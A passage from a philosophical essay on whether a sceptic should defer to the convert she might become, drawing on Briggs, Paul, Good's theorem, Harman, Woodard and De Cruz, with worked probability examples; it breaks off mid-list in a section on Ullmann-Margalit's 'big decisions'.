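Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly. So your credence in heads now, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95, and *D* is 0.05. Persi's report warrants high confidence, but slightly less than the certainty you will have.

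### What the sceptic should expect

Briggs's own counterexample is close to the sceptic's situation. An agnostic is thinking of taking a PhD at William James University, where she expects the atmosphere to make her a theist. If the university would teach her to notice evidence that she is now bad at gathering, she should defer to the theist she would become. If it would only ruin her standards, she should ignore that theist's opinion. It might also do some of each, and then she would have to estimate the size of each effect to decide how far to defer.

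To keep the arithmetic simple, let the sceptic's credence that the members' religion is true be 0.1 from now on. She thinks the year would convert her with a probability of 0.8 if the religion is true and 0.6 if it is false, and converts have a credence of 0.9. The probability that she will convert is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62

If she doesn't convert, that will be slight evidence against the religion, and her credence should fall to about 0.05. Her expected later credence is then:

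0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58

The unrestricted principle would have her raise her credence from 0.1 to nearly 0.6 before she has packed a bag. But she can also work out how likely the religion is to be true, supposing that she converts:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.13

So her conversion would be only very weak evidence for the religion, because she thinks she would probably convert even if it were false. Briggs's *D* is 0.77 here, which means most of the convert's confidence would not depend on whether her beliefs were true.

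Now suppose that the year would convert only 2 per cent of people like her if the religion were false. The same calculation gives:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82

The convert is equally confident in both cases, and the experience might feel exactly the same.

| Chance that she converts if the religion is false | Credence she should now have, supposing that she converts |
|---|---|
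| 60% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 9% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.90 |

If the figure were about 1 per cent, conversion would support the convert's credence of 0.9, and the sceptic could treat the convert as an expert. Conversion would then be so much rarer that the sceptic's expected later credence would be 0.1, the same as her present one. So if her expected later credence is far above her present one, either she has failed to take account of something she already knows, or she expects the year to move her further than the evidence would.

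*Deference done better* proposes a practical test, under which deferring to someone means preferring to make every decision using their opinions instead of your own. The convert would bet at even odds that her religion is true. If the sceptic accepts the 60 per cent figure, she would not want the convert to place that bet with the sceptic's money.

The bookmaker could still exploit her. Given her own probabilities, she would sell him a $1 ticket on the religion for 13 cents, with the sale cancelled if she doesn't convert. She would also accept a side bet that pays her 29 cents if she converts and costs her 48 cents if she doesn't. If she converts, she will buy the ticket back for 90 cents, losing 77 cents on the ticket and winning 29 cents on the side bet. She therefore loses 48 cents whether or not she converts.

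If she is nevertheless right to stay at 0.13, as the counterexamples suggest, this kind of betting argument can lead to a false conclusion. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether philosophers should then also distrust the similar argument for conditionalisation. Briggs thinks they shouldn't, because someone who violates conditionalisation has earlier and later credences that don't fit together, whereas the sceptic only suspects that hers won't. Briggs calls this self-doubt and sees nothing wrong with it when the suspicion is reasonable. The sceptic could protect herself from the bookmaker by adopting the convert's confidence on the supposition that she will convert, but then she would already be making the mistake she expects to make after converting.

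### Two estimates of the same year

The result now depends on how often the year would convert people to a false religion, and the year may change the sceptic's opinion about that too. Her estimate is 60 per cent, but as a convert she might say 2 per cent, much as she earlier replaced her 0.4 with 0.01. She would then calculate a probability of 0.82 and conclude that her conversion was nearly as good a guide as she had felt it to be.

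A compromise helps the convert less than one might expect. Suppose the sceptic gives each estimate a credence of 0.5, so that the overall chance of converting to a false religion is 31 per cent. Supposing that she converts, her credence should be:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.31) ≈ 0.22

This is much closer to 0.13 than to 0.82. Her own conversion would be some evidence that people convert easily, and therefore that the higher estimate is correct.

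Elga argues that you should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely you would have thought her to be right if the two of you disagreed, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. In his example, you and a friend consider each other equally good judges of horse races. You watch many races together and often disagree about which horse won. If you were 70 per cent confident in your own verdict each time, you would end up convinced that you were the better judge, though you had learned only that your friend kept disagreeing with you. By the same reasoning, the convert can't show that her judgement has improved by counting her years of unbelief as errors, and the sceptic can't dismiss the convert just for believing.

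The rule works for horse races because the friends can assess each other's eyesight without first agreeing on who won. Elga contrasts them with Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most related questions, including those about souls and rights. If Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's reliability. He thinks the same can happen within one life, after a spiritual revelation or a sudden loss of faith. The earlier and later selves may inevitably "regard each other as not to be trusted".

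In that situation Elga's rule gives no definite answer. He also declines to say how to assess an adviser's competence, which he considers as large a question as when evidence supports a hypothesis. So his account explains why the sceptic may not have to defer to the convert, but for the same reason the convert may not have to defer to the sceptic.

The sceptic and the convert probably have more in common than Ann and Beth, however, because they disagree about a frequency, which both can work out. Suppose five communities with incompatible doctrines each convert 60 per cent of the guests who stay for a year. Both can accept that at most one community is right, so at least four convert 60 per cent of these guests to false doctrines. The convert may reply that her own community's year is different, with less pressure and more honest discussion of doubts, and they could investigate that claim.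 If the only difference she can offer is that her community's doctrines are true, she has returned to the disputed question, and the sceptic has no reason to lower her estimate of 60 per cent.

### Being glad afterwards

The sceptic may expect to be glad that she joined, even if she discounts what she would then believe. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a harmless example. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, because she knows that she would love the child and would not wish that she had waited, but Harman thinks she should still wait.

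Harman denies that the young mother's gladness would be a kind of delusion. The mother can recognise that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that has this child in it, because she loves the child. At fourteen she doesn't yet love anyone in this way, so the preference would not be reasonable. Harman therefore rejects a reflection principle for desires, on which you should now prefer whatever you expect to prefer reasonably later, provided that you won't be in a worse position to judge. She suggests that beliefs may be different because they aim at the truth whenever a person holds them; whether God exists, for example, doesn't depend on whom the sceptic has come to love.

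The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would later have a different child and love him. Harman argues that waiting is much the better choice, even though the girl would be glad either way. Nor should the girl choose whatever would make her gladder, because strength of feeling is a poor guide to such things. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be far gladder to have had the fifth child than to have stopped at four.

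Harman's most controversial example is about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult he will become. She thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people would dispute, but her criticism of the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on that claim. She objects that the adult they expect to love will have a character shaped by deafness, and no such person exists yet when they have to decide.

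Harman still thinks future gladness is usually a good sign, but not when it would come from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A possible reason follows from the sceptic's calculation. Harman's gladness about an evening's work is some evidence that working was the better choice, because she would probably not have been glad if the work had achieved nothing. But the mother would be glad of her child whether or not it was wise to have a baby at fourteen, so her gladness is no evidence that it was.

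Pettigrew could accept all this and still give some weight to the values the girl would have as a mother, since on his method those values help determine which choice is best and are not just evidence about it. But he would then have to explain why she should give any weight to a love she will feel only if she makes what Harman considers the wrong choice.

Harman treats joining the army reserves in peacetime as a similar case. The recruit expects to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to approve of the change, though she now likes her tendency to challenge it. The sceptic could be glad in the same way, because she has come to love the other members or can no longer imagine life without prayer. But she might also be glad that someone sat with the hospice patients at night. She already cares about that, so she can count it as a reason now.

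## Refusing to examine a view for fear of being changed by it

If the sceptic thinks that a year in the community would probably convert her even if its religion were false, she may decide not to go. The members could then ask how she can call herself open-minded when she won't look at what they consider their best evidence. Paul (2021) argues in *The Paradox of Empathy* that a refusal like hers can be reasonable.

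### Open-mindedness and mental corruption

Paul starts from the truism that anyone who cares about the truth should be open to new evidence, including evidence against her own beliefs. Sometimes a person can assess that evidence only by empathising with someone who holds the other view, in the strong sense of taking up that person's perspective. But doing so may alter the faculties she uses to assess evidence, and the change may look like damage by her present standards. Paul calls this "mental corruption". Her concern for truth therefore gives her reason both to take up the other perspective and to avoid it.

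Most empathy carries little risk of changing a person's own views. A novelist can spend years imagining a murderer's thoughts without coming to approve of murder. The paradox arises when a person has to live by a view to understand it.

Paul illustrates this by revising the story of Ulysses. In Homer, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song is a trap. In Paul's version, people who have heard the song praise it, while people who haven't say that it has corrupted the listeners. Ulysses can't find out who is right by asking them, because listeners would praise the song whether it was as good as they claim or had ruined their judgement, and outsiders would warn him in either case. He could listen for himself, but then he would probably end up praising it too.

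*Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, by Blanchard and Paul, describes the same standoff between religious believers and sceptics. The believer credits his faith to the *sensus divinitatis*, the theologian John Calvin's name for a human capacity to sense God. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares using it to tasting honey or seeing red for the first time. The believer thinks this capacity works only in people who are willing to submit to God, so he urges the sceptic to pray and to become willing. The sceptic is happy to read theology, but he fears that he would find apparent evidence for God only after religious practice had changed his values and judgement. The believer can have the same fear in reverse. If he thinks that unbelief comes from sin, which damages the capacity to sense God, he has reason to avoid spending a year among sceptics.

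People who refuse to examine a view for fear of being changed by it fear error, but they also fear becoming someone they wouldn't now recognise as themselves. Blanchard and Paul note that the sceptic risks losing his present self "whether or not God really exists". That risk may be a good reason to stay away, as it was for Parfit's young Russian, who feared that he would lose his ideals if he became wealthy, but it has no bearing on whether the view is true. Someone who would refuse to examine a view even if he knew that it contained nothing false is protecting something other than his judgement.

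### Disagreeing with a possible self

Blanchard and Paul distinguish two ways to convert. A woman who grew up without religion might come across arguments for God's existence and find them convincing. Her earlier self had never heard these arguments, so she needn't treat that self as an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well placed to judge. Another woman might have the same facts as before but see them in a new light, and be unable to imagine her way back into her old view. Blanchard and Paul argue that she can't tell from any neutral position whether she has advanced or regressed, so she should regard her former self as a peer.

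They recommend that she respond as she would to any other peer who disagreed with her. Some philosophers think a person may stand firm, in which case the convert can keep her credence of 0.9. Others think she should move towards her peer's view, perhaps to 0.5, halfway back to the sceptic's 0.1.

But the convert may have better information than this. If she had a 60 per cent chance of converting even to a false religion, her conversion supports only the earlier figure of 0.13, and splitting the difference would leave her far too confident. Splitting the difference also works badly with selves who don't exist yet. The sceptic might become a convinced member of any of five communities with incompatible doctrines, and she can't move halfway towards all of them.

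### Good's theorem

The members could support their complaint with a theorem. In 1967, the statistician I.J. Good proved that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who will update by conditionalisation and then choose the act with the highest expected value. Evidence is free if getting it does not itself make the person worse off or change the available acts or the values of their outcomes. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

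Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it is best not to bet. But one horse has a 75 per cent chance if it rains, and the other has a 75 per cent chance if the sun shines. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast first can bet on the right horse, with an expected gain in dollars of:

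0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25

The general proof is short. Whatever a person learns, she can still choose the act that looked best before. So the best act after learning is at least as good, by her new credences, as that earlier favourite. Averaged over everything she might learn, the earlier favourite is worth exactly what it is worth now. In symbols, where *E* stands for each thing she might learn and EU for expected value:

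Σ *P*(*E*) × max EU(*A* | *E*) ≥ max EU(*A*)

The left side is the value of learning before choosing an act *A*, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if the same act would be best whatever she learned.

### Where the theorem fails

Suppose that acting on the members' religion, by committing her life and savings to it, is worth +10 to the sceptic if the religion is true and −10 if it is false. Not acting is worth 0. At her credence of 0.1, acting now is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so she doesn't act. If she spends the year in the community, she will act if she converts and not otherwise. On her earlier conversion figures (0.8 if the religion is true, 0.6 if not), the year is worth:

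0.1 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = −4.6

If the year would convert only 2 per cent of people like her to a false religion, it is worth:

0.1 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.62

The break-even point is just under 9 per cent.

The −4.6 is consistent with Good's proof, because the sceptic doesn't expect to conditionalise. If she could trust herself to convert and then stop at a credence of 0.13, she still wouldn't act, and the year would be worth 0. She loses 4.6 because the convert's credence rises to 0.9, and she would act on it. After the more selective year, the convert is also a little too confident, since her conversion supports only 0.82. But she would act at either credence, so the overconfidence doesn't change this decision.

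The same thing happens if the sceptic cares only about being right. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, on which gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences. The sceptic's expected Brier penalty is 0.09 if she stays at home, about 0.46 after the indiscriminate year and about 0.03 after the selective one.

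Neth shows that the problem is very general. Good's theorem applies only if a person is certain beforehand that she will conditionalise, and few people have good reason to be certain of this. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before she bets on the next. She can make a modest bet, which wins or loses $1, or a rash one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees heads, her credence in heads on the next toss should rise to 2/3, which makes a modest bet on heads worth a third of a dollar. But if she overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent sure of heads, she will make the rash bet, which is worth −$2 at a credence of 2/3. If she thinks beforehand that the chance of overreacting is above 1/7, she should look away, even if she would not in fact have overreacted.

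Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on uncertain information by Richard Jeffrey's rule. So indefinite evidence isn't what causes the trouble, although the members might say that religious experience is too indefinite for any of this to apply. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think that the theorem may be false for other reasons, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. This fits the sceptic's case well, because after the selective year, whether she acts depends largely on whether the religion is true, whereas after the indiscriminate year it depends mostly on whether she went.

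In *Unbound Odysseus*, Webb and Rosenbaum (2025) approach the paradox through psychoanalysis. They note that Paul also values openness to discovery, which she thinks takes "a sense of playfulness and optimism". They suggest that an account of how people develop might help dissolve the conflict. Such an account may well explain why some people find new perspectives less threatening than others. But a playful and optimistic sceptic who accepted the 60 per cent figure would still get −4.6.

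### An excuse for dogmatists

If the sceptic may refuse to spend a year in the community, perhaps a man in a deluded sect may refuse to read a critic's book, since he too expects it to damage his judgement. The more confident he is, the stronger his case for refusing becomes under this calculation. With a credence of 0.1 that the other side is right, the sceptic can accept a risk of nearly 9 per cent that the year would convert her to a falsehood. If his credence is 0.001 and his other figures match hers, he can accept a risk of less than 0.1 per cent. The calculation gives him no reason to doubt his initial credence.

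Confidence alone doesn't justify his refusal to read the book. Good's theorem applies however confident he is, so if he would weigh the book properly, he can't expect to lose anything but time by reading it. To justify refusing, he has to claim that the book would make him reason badly, and he can check that claim against what has happened to other readers. If only one in twenty readers like him changed sides, his expected loss is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, even if every one of them was wrong to change. A year of fasting, little sleep and constant company is more likely to overwhelm someone's judgement than a book is, so Blanchard and Paul's sceptic is sensible to read theology but not practise religion.

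If the man thinks that a year among outsiders would make him believe whatever they believe, he should also wonder whether thirty years in the sect have done the same. The sceptic should ask this about her own upbringing and her mostly secular friends. Neither of them learns anything by refusing to examine the other view. The man should be no more confident after throwing the book away than he was before, and if he knows that careful readers found it convincing, that is already some evidence against his view.

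So the objection succeeds against people who use fear of corruption to avoid ordinary arguments, but it is weaker against someone with independent evidence that a particular process would convince people whether or not its message was true.

### Signs of corruption

The rate of false conversions remains the best sign, but a sceptic who can't count cases can look at how the process works. Exhaustion and isolation are bad signs because they could make people more receptive to almost any doctrine.

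However, a process that bypasses argument isn't always corrupting. Mary learns what red looks like by seeing it. Neth leaves aside people who depart from conditionalisation in a way that brings them closer to the truth, as a clairvoyant would. The members think that prayer does something similar for them, but the sceptic already wanted evidence that such an ability exists. A woman who gained colour vision could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and her colour-blind friends could check by tasting them. If the members can offer no comparable evidence, the sceptic has less reason to trust the result of prayer, though it doesn't follow that prayer has corrupted them.

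Another good sign is that a convert can still explain her old view in a way its holders would accept, because she can then compare the two views. But Blanchard and Paul remark that parents find it very hard to imagine themselves back in their life before their child, and nobody concludes that parenthood has corrupted them. The community's rules are more informative. If guests can't phone their friends or read critics, they have fewer chances to discover a mistake. A community with true doctrines might impose such rules because it feared corruption from outside, but its guests' conversions would still be weaker evidence for those doctrines.

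### Limiting the risk

The sceptic could spend a weekend in the community first. She wouldn't get the evidence supposed to come with long practice, but she could see how much the guests sleep and whether anyone discusses doubts. Suppose she gives equal credence to the 60 per cent and 2 per cent figures, and would learn from the weekend which is right without her standards changing. Going straight into the year is worth (−4.6 + 0.62) ÷ 2 = −1.99. After a weekend visit, she would stay on only if the figure were 2 per cent, so starting with the weekend is worth 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31. She should decide in advance how many visits to make, though, because otherwise she may judge each new visit by standards that the earlier ones have altered.

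She could also restrict what she does afterwards. Neth mentions teachers who mark essays without seeing the names, because they expect to give a student's earlier grades too much weight. Similarly, the sceptic might lock up her savings and arrange to make no permanent commitment until she has spent six months away from the community. Suppose the conviction of 75 per cent of converts would survive those months if the religion were true, but only 5 per cent if it were false. Even the indiscriminate year would then be worth:

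0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.33

The delay helps only if false convictions fade faster than true ones. In Homer, the rope is enough because Ulysses is safe once the ship has passed the Sirens. In Paul's version, the listeners go on praising the song, so he might sail back as soon as his crew untied him. The sceptic could give a friend a veto over her savings, but a friend who only applied the sceptic's old standards would block a commitment to a true religion as readily as to a false one. It would be better for the friend and a member to agree beforehand on what counts as a good reason to release the money.

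Blanchard and Paul discuss a less drastic precaution, which the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed for people who come to believe in God by practising religion. Garber thinks they should keep their belief but go on reviewing the evidence, and be extremely cautious about relying on the belief when the stakes are high. A convert would review the evidence by her new standards, so she might not notice a mistake. But she can accept the need for caution without giving up those standards, because she knows that a false religion could have left her feeling just as sure.

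## What the testimony of converts is worth

Before the sceptic risks even a weekend in the community, she can ask people who have already converted. They can tell her that life there is good and that the community's religion is true. Converts know whether they are glad to be there, so they may be reliable witnesses to the first claim. They may be poor witnesses to the second, because their gladness doesn't settle whether there is a God.

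### Whether the life is good

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine that Mary, in her black-and-white room, reads a flyer for a funfair. One attraction is the Mystery Closet, where customers have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands of people have tried it, all of whom greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so she should go in if she can.

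Paul would object that Mary's choice is inauthentic because she relies on other people's valuations instead of her own. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa answer that deliberation can be first-personal in two ways. A person can imagine an experience from the inside, or she can aim to satisfy her own desires. They think authenticity requires only the second, which testimony can help with. Paul gives the example of Anne, who has always expected parenthood to make her miserable but has a child because of evidence to the contrary. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa think Anne has simply learned that she was probably wrong about what would satisfy her.

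Paul accepts that Mary can rationally trust the customers. Paul still worries that people differ widely in how they value experiences such as parenthood. Her critics agree that this makes testimony harder to use, but they deny that the difficulty has anything to do with transformation. They borrow an example from Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though you know what toothpaste is like.

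That seems right, but the closet has another advantage over most real cases, which is that Mary hears from everyone who went in. The sceptic hears mainly from people who stayed. Suppose that 100 people have tried life in the community, with these results:

| Group | People | Glad they tried it | Share who are glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Left | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 53 | 53% |

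If the sceptic asks only the members, she will hear that 95 per cent are glad. The members are telling the truth, but she wanted to know how people fare when they try the life, and 53 per cent of those who try it are glad. The 95 per cent figure would apply to her only if she already knew she would stay.

The people who left are also harder to find. If she traces 20 of the 60 leavers and 5 of them are glad, then 43 of the 60 people she has reached are glad, or about 72 per cent. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 43 per cent, if none of the other 40 leavers is glad, to 83 per cent, if all of them are. She would learn more by finding ten more leavers than by interviewing every member again.

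Even the right percentage leaves out how strongly people feel. Suppose that trying the life was worth +5 to each of the 53 and −10 to each of the other 47, compared with never having tried it. The average is then:

0.53 × 5 + 0.47 × (−10) = −2.05

So trying the life would have a negative expected value for a random member of this group, although most of them were glad.

The sceptic is also not a random member of the group. Sarah Moss's argument about women who decline an epidural showed that an average can mislead someone who belongs to an unusual subgroup. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moss also holds that a woman doesn't know her chances if she merely can't rule out that she belongs to the subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 100 guests arrived as sceptics. Four stayed and were all glad, and 3 of the 16 who left were glad, so 7 of the 20, or 35 per cent, were glad. That figure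 is probably a better guide for the sceptic than 53 per cent, but the trait that matters might instead be how well she sleeps in a dormitory, and she may not know which it is.

Pettigrew argues that Moss's argument fails even as a defence of Paul. Moss's argument at least seems to differ from Paul's, because it would apply equally to a patient choosing between two painkillers that cause no unfamiliar sensations.

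Even if nobody ever left, the conversion itself might produce the converts' satisfaction. In Paul's vampire story, one neighbour was a vegetarian who practised Buddhism and hot yoga until a vampire bit her against her will. Now she loves being a vampire. If the bite has this effect on everyone, a survey of vampires would find 100 per cent satisfaction, whatever they had valued as humans.

The sceptic can partly avoid this problem by asking for descriptions as well as verdicts. A member who calls the life wonderful is judging it by her new values, but she can also say that she sleeps six hours a night and sees her sister twice a year. The sceptic can judge those facts by her own values. The sceptic can also watch the members. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa point out that nobody needs testimony to know that a dog racing along a beach after a seagull is enjoying itself. Similarly, she might learn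 something from seeing the members' faces at five in the morning that she wouldn't learn from their answers.

### Whether the worldview is true

Suppose that every customer leaves the Mystery Closet convinced that there was an angel inside. Mary still has a good reason to go in, because the customers know whether they valued the experience. But if the closet contained a gas that made people see angels, the customers would agree just as completely. Their agreement shows that the closet reliably produces the belief. To count their agreement as evidence of an angel, Mary needs reason to think that they would have been less likely to agree without one.

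The philosophers George Berkeley and Joseph Butler, both Anglican bishops, thought that some conversions provide such a reason. Berkeley pointed to early Christians who had converted in spite of their prejudices, and asked, "is not their testimony so much the stronger?" (Woodard, *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, 2025). Butler similarly took it as evidence for Christ's miracles that many of the people said to have witnessed them became Christians, although it made their lives harder.

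The sceptic's credence in the members' religion is 0.1. Suppose that a guest who arrives hoping to believe would convert with a probability of 0.9 if the religion is true and 0.6 if it is false. If he converts, and the sceptic knows nothing else about his reasons, her credence should rise only to about 0.14. Her own conversion would similarly have supported a credence of only 0.13.

A hostile guest is much less likely to convert. If the probabilities are 0.2 if the religion is true and 0.01 if it is false, his conversion should raise her credence to:

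(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

So Berkeley is right if hostility protects people against false conversions more than against true ones. But hostility may just make people less likely to convert in general. If the hostile guest is a third as likely as the eager one to convert, whether the view is true or false, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, and the result is 0.14 again. His conversion is then more surprising than the eager guest's, but it is no better as evidence.

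The sceptic also needs to know how many hostile guests there were. If there were 1,000, then on the first set of figures about 10 would convert if the religion is false, and about 200 if it is true. Ten conversions could fill a book with remarkable stories, but the failure of the other 990 guests to convert would be strong evidence against the religion.

Woodard gives more weight to people who lose something by changing their minds than to those who gain by it, because the first group is less likely to have had an ulterior motive. But she notes that people who join cults may also give up a great deal, and that the benefits they feel may outweigh what they lose. A convert who loses his job and his old friends may gain forty new friends at once, and an outsider who counts only the losses will overestimate how good the convert's reasons were.

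### What a change of mind adds

Arguing with someone who used to agree with you can be unsettling. In Woodard's example, Alex defends pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that ties the meaning and truth of ideas to their practical consequences, and Brisa thinks it superficial. If Alex then reveals that he used to share her objections, she can no longer assume that he hasn't understood them. Although she hasn't heard any new argument for pragmatism, she has some reason to think that Alex has considered the question more carefully than she has, and that there are arguments she hasn't met. Woodard concludes that Brisa should usually look into the question again rather than simply adopt Alex's opinion.

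Woodard thinks such cases also make it harder to attribute a disagreement to both sides reasoning well from different starting points, since Alex started where Brisa is now. This argument is persuasive if Alex changed his mind by standards that he and Brisa still share. It is less persuasive for a convert who used to think that a sense of presence in prayer would be common in a world without God and now thinks it would hardly ever occur. She started with the sceptic's view, but she may have changed her standards rather than applied them further. The sceptic should therefore ask what she learned that changed her estimate. If she can name something, the sceptic can examine it too.

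De Cruz considers what to do when there is no chance to ask a convert for her reasons. In the example, Miguel and Catherine are philosophers who have been friends since graduate school and regard each other as epistemic peers. Both were atheists, but when they meet at a conference after a year apart, Miguel learns that Catherine now believes in God. She has to rush to the airport before she can explain why.

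If two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, each should become less confident. But if one says that 2 + 2 = 5, the other should conclude that something has gone wrong with her friend. De Cruz thinks it is hard to tell which case a conversion resembles, because conversion transforms the convert's beliefs, goals and attitudes. Catherine was Miguel's peer last year, but he can't be sure she still is, so her new belief has no straightforward value as evidence.

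De Cruz takes from Christensen a principle called Independence. Under it, Miguel has to judge a convert's testimony without relying on his own reasoning about the disputed question, as in Elga's horse races. He therefore can't assume that anyone who comes to believe in God must have lost her judgement, because he would be using his atheism to discredit testimony against it. He can still ask whether the convert has been ill or has become careless about other subjects.

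He can also ask what caused the change. De Cruz cites research in which people convert partly because they form close ties with members of a religion or want to improve themselves. Some young French converts to Islam, for example, thought regular prayer and fasting would make them more disciplined. Such motives may be sensible, but they have little bearing on whether the religion is true. Miguel's upbringing in a liberal environment where atheism was common has little bearing on that either. Unless Catherine's conversion involved something worse than ordinary influences, such as coercion, he can't dismiss her belief because of its causes and keep his own.

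De Cruz concludes that Miguel should give Catherine's belief some initial weight and write to ask for her reasons. She adds that it makes sense to trust friends more than strangers, partly because friends are less likely to deceive us. That is a good reason to believe Catherine's account of what happened to her, though an honest friend can still misinterpret the experience.

### Converts who stop listening

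Catherine also knows from her own experience that her religious beliefs can change. De Cruz thinks this should make her more open to people who disagree with her. DiPaolo (2020), in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, gives a reason to fear it could make her less open.

DiPaolo starts from a familiar criticism, "You just believe that because you were raised to believe it!" A convert can reply that she was raised to believe the opposite. He argues that if the criticism is only about where a belief came from, a certain kind of convert is immune to it. Much seems to depend on how she converted. A man indoctrinated by a sect can truthfully say that his parents didn't give him his beliefs, but indoctrination is also a bad reason to hold them. Someone who converted because she wanted the beliefs to be true is not much better off. A convert who weighed the reasons and found them convincing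 has a good answer to the criticism.

But DiPaolo thinks that the criticism is often really about closed-mindedness, and having converted may make the same convert more vulnerable to that charge. Psychologists have described "moral self-licensing", in which people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. DiPaolo suggests that converts may do something similar with their beliefs. A convert may feel that changing her whole outlook proved her open-mindedness and that she needn't prove it again, so she may stop listening to an objection when she remembers that she used to make it herself.

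This is an argument by analogy, so it shows how converts could become closed-minded but not how many do. If a convert weighed the arguments carefully ten years ago, her report of what persuaded her may be as valuable as ever, but the fact that she has never wavered since counts for less. The sceptic can ask her for the best objection she has heard in those ten years, and it would be a bad sign if she could think only of the ones she knew when she converted.

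### People who left, and people who crossed twice

The members say their best evidence is available only to those who take part. People who have left did take part, so they aren't like someone who has never tasted honey. A woman might pray in the community for three years, often feel a sense of presence, and then decide that she had been sensing her own tiredness. She has had the experience but rejects the members' interpretation of it.

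The members may reply that she never truly opened herself to God. They might be right, and they might have noticed it at the time. But if their only evidence is that she left, they are counting only those who end up believing as having practised properly. Everyone who practises properly will then agree with the members by definition, so their agreement is no evidence of anything.

Leavers aren't neutral either. They have changed their minds too, so they can become just as complacent as converts. Woodard quotes the novelist Julian Barnes: "We always believe that changing our mind is an improvement". Leavers may also want to justify the years they lost, and people tend to invent good reasons for a change afterwards. Many of the 60 who left may have done so for practical reasons, such as looking after a parent or wanting a warmer bedroom. The sceptic should ask each of them separately whether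 the life was good and whether the religion is true, because some who were miserable may still believe the doctrines, and some who think them false may miss the singing every day.

She might also compare how many people move in each direction. Someone once asked the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus why pupils of other schools went over to the Epicureans but no Epicurean ever left. He joked that men may become eunuchs, but a eunuch never becomes a man. People can move in only one direction because the change is hard to reverse. If new members hand over their savings, for example, their staying is weaker evidence that they remain convinced.

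The totals can mislead as well. Suppose 1,000 people in the nearby town know the community well, and 30 of them join over ten years. In the same period, 10 of the 50 original members leave. Three times as many people have joined as left, but only 3 per cent of the townspeople joined, compared with the 20 per cent of original members who left.

Someone who joins, leaves and joins again has judged the life from outside after living it, which a first-time convert has never done. Novelty is also less likely to explain her second conversion. But a person who changes her mind often may just be fickle. The philosopher Hilary Putnam revised his views so often that a joke dictionary named a unit of time after him, as in what one thought "three or four hilaries ago". Putnam gave detailed reasons for his changes, however, and readers could assess those without deciding whether he was fickle.

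Augustine faced this problem with his friend Honoratus, whom he had converted with much difficulty to Manichaeism, a religion that explained the world as a struggle between light and darkness. After becoming a Christian, Augustine had to write to Honoratus and admit his mistake. Honoratus could reasonably have wondered whether Augustine had been deceived again. De Cruz points out that Augustine offers his own conversion as evidence in his *Confessions*, but not in this letter. Here he argues that the supposed contradictions between the Old and New Testaments, which both men had taken as a reason to reject Christianity, are less serious than they had thought. Honoratus could check that by reading the passages. If Augustine was right, Honoratus had one less objection to Christianity but still needed a reason to believe it.

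## Opting, converting and drifting

The sceptic may hear very different stories when she asks members how they joined. One woman weighed the decision for months before signing anything. One man says he realised one night that he had no choice. Another came for the singing, took a room nearby, began helping at the hospice, and can't say when he became a member. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these routes opting, converting and drifting in her essay *Opting* (1984/85). She returned to them in *Big Decisions* (2006), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the forerunners of Paul's work.

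### What makes a decision big

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Some decisions are too small for the theory. Someone offered a bowl of identical sweets has no reason to prefer any of them, so she just picks one. Other decisions may be too big. In Ullmann-Margalit's sense, a person opts when four conditions hold:

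1. The options are likely to transform the core of her beliefs and desires.
2. She can't go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
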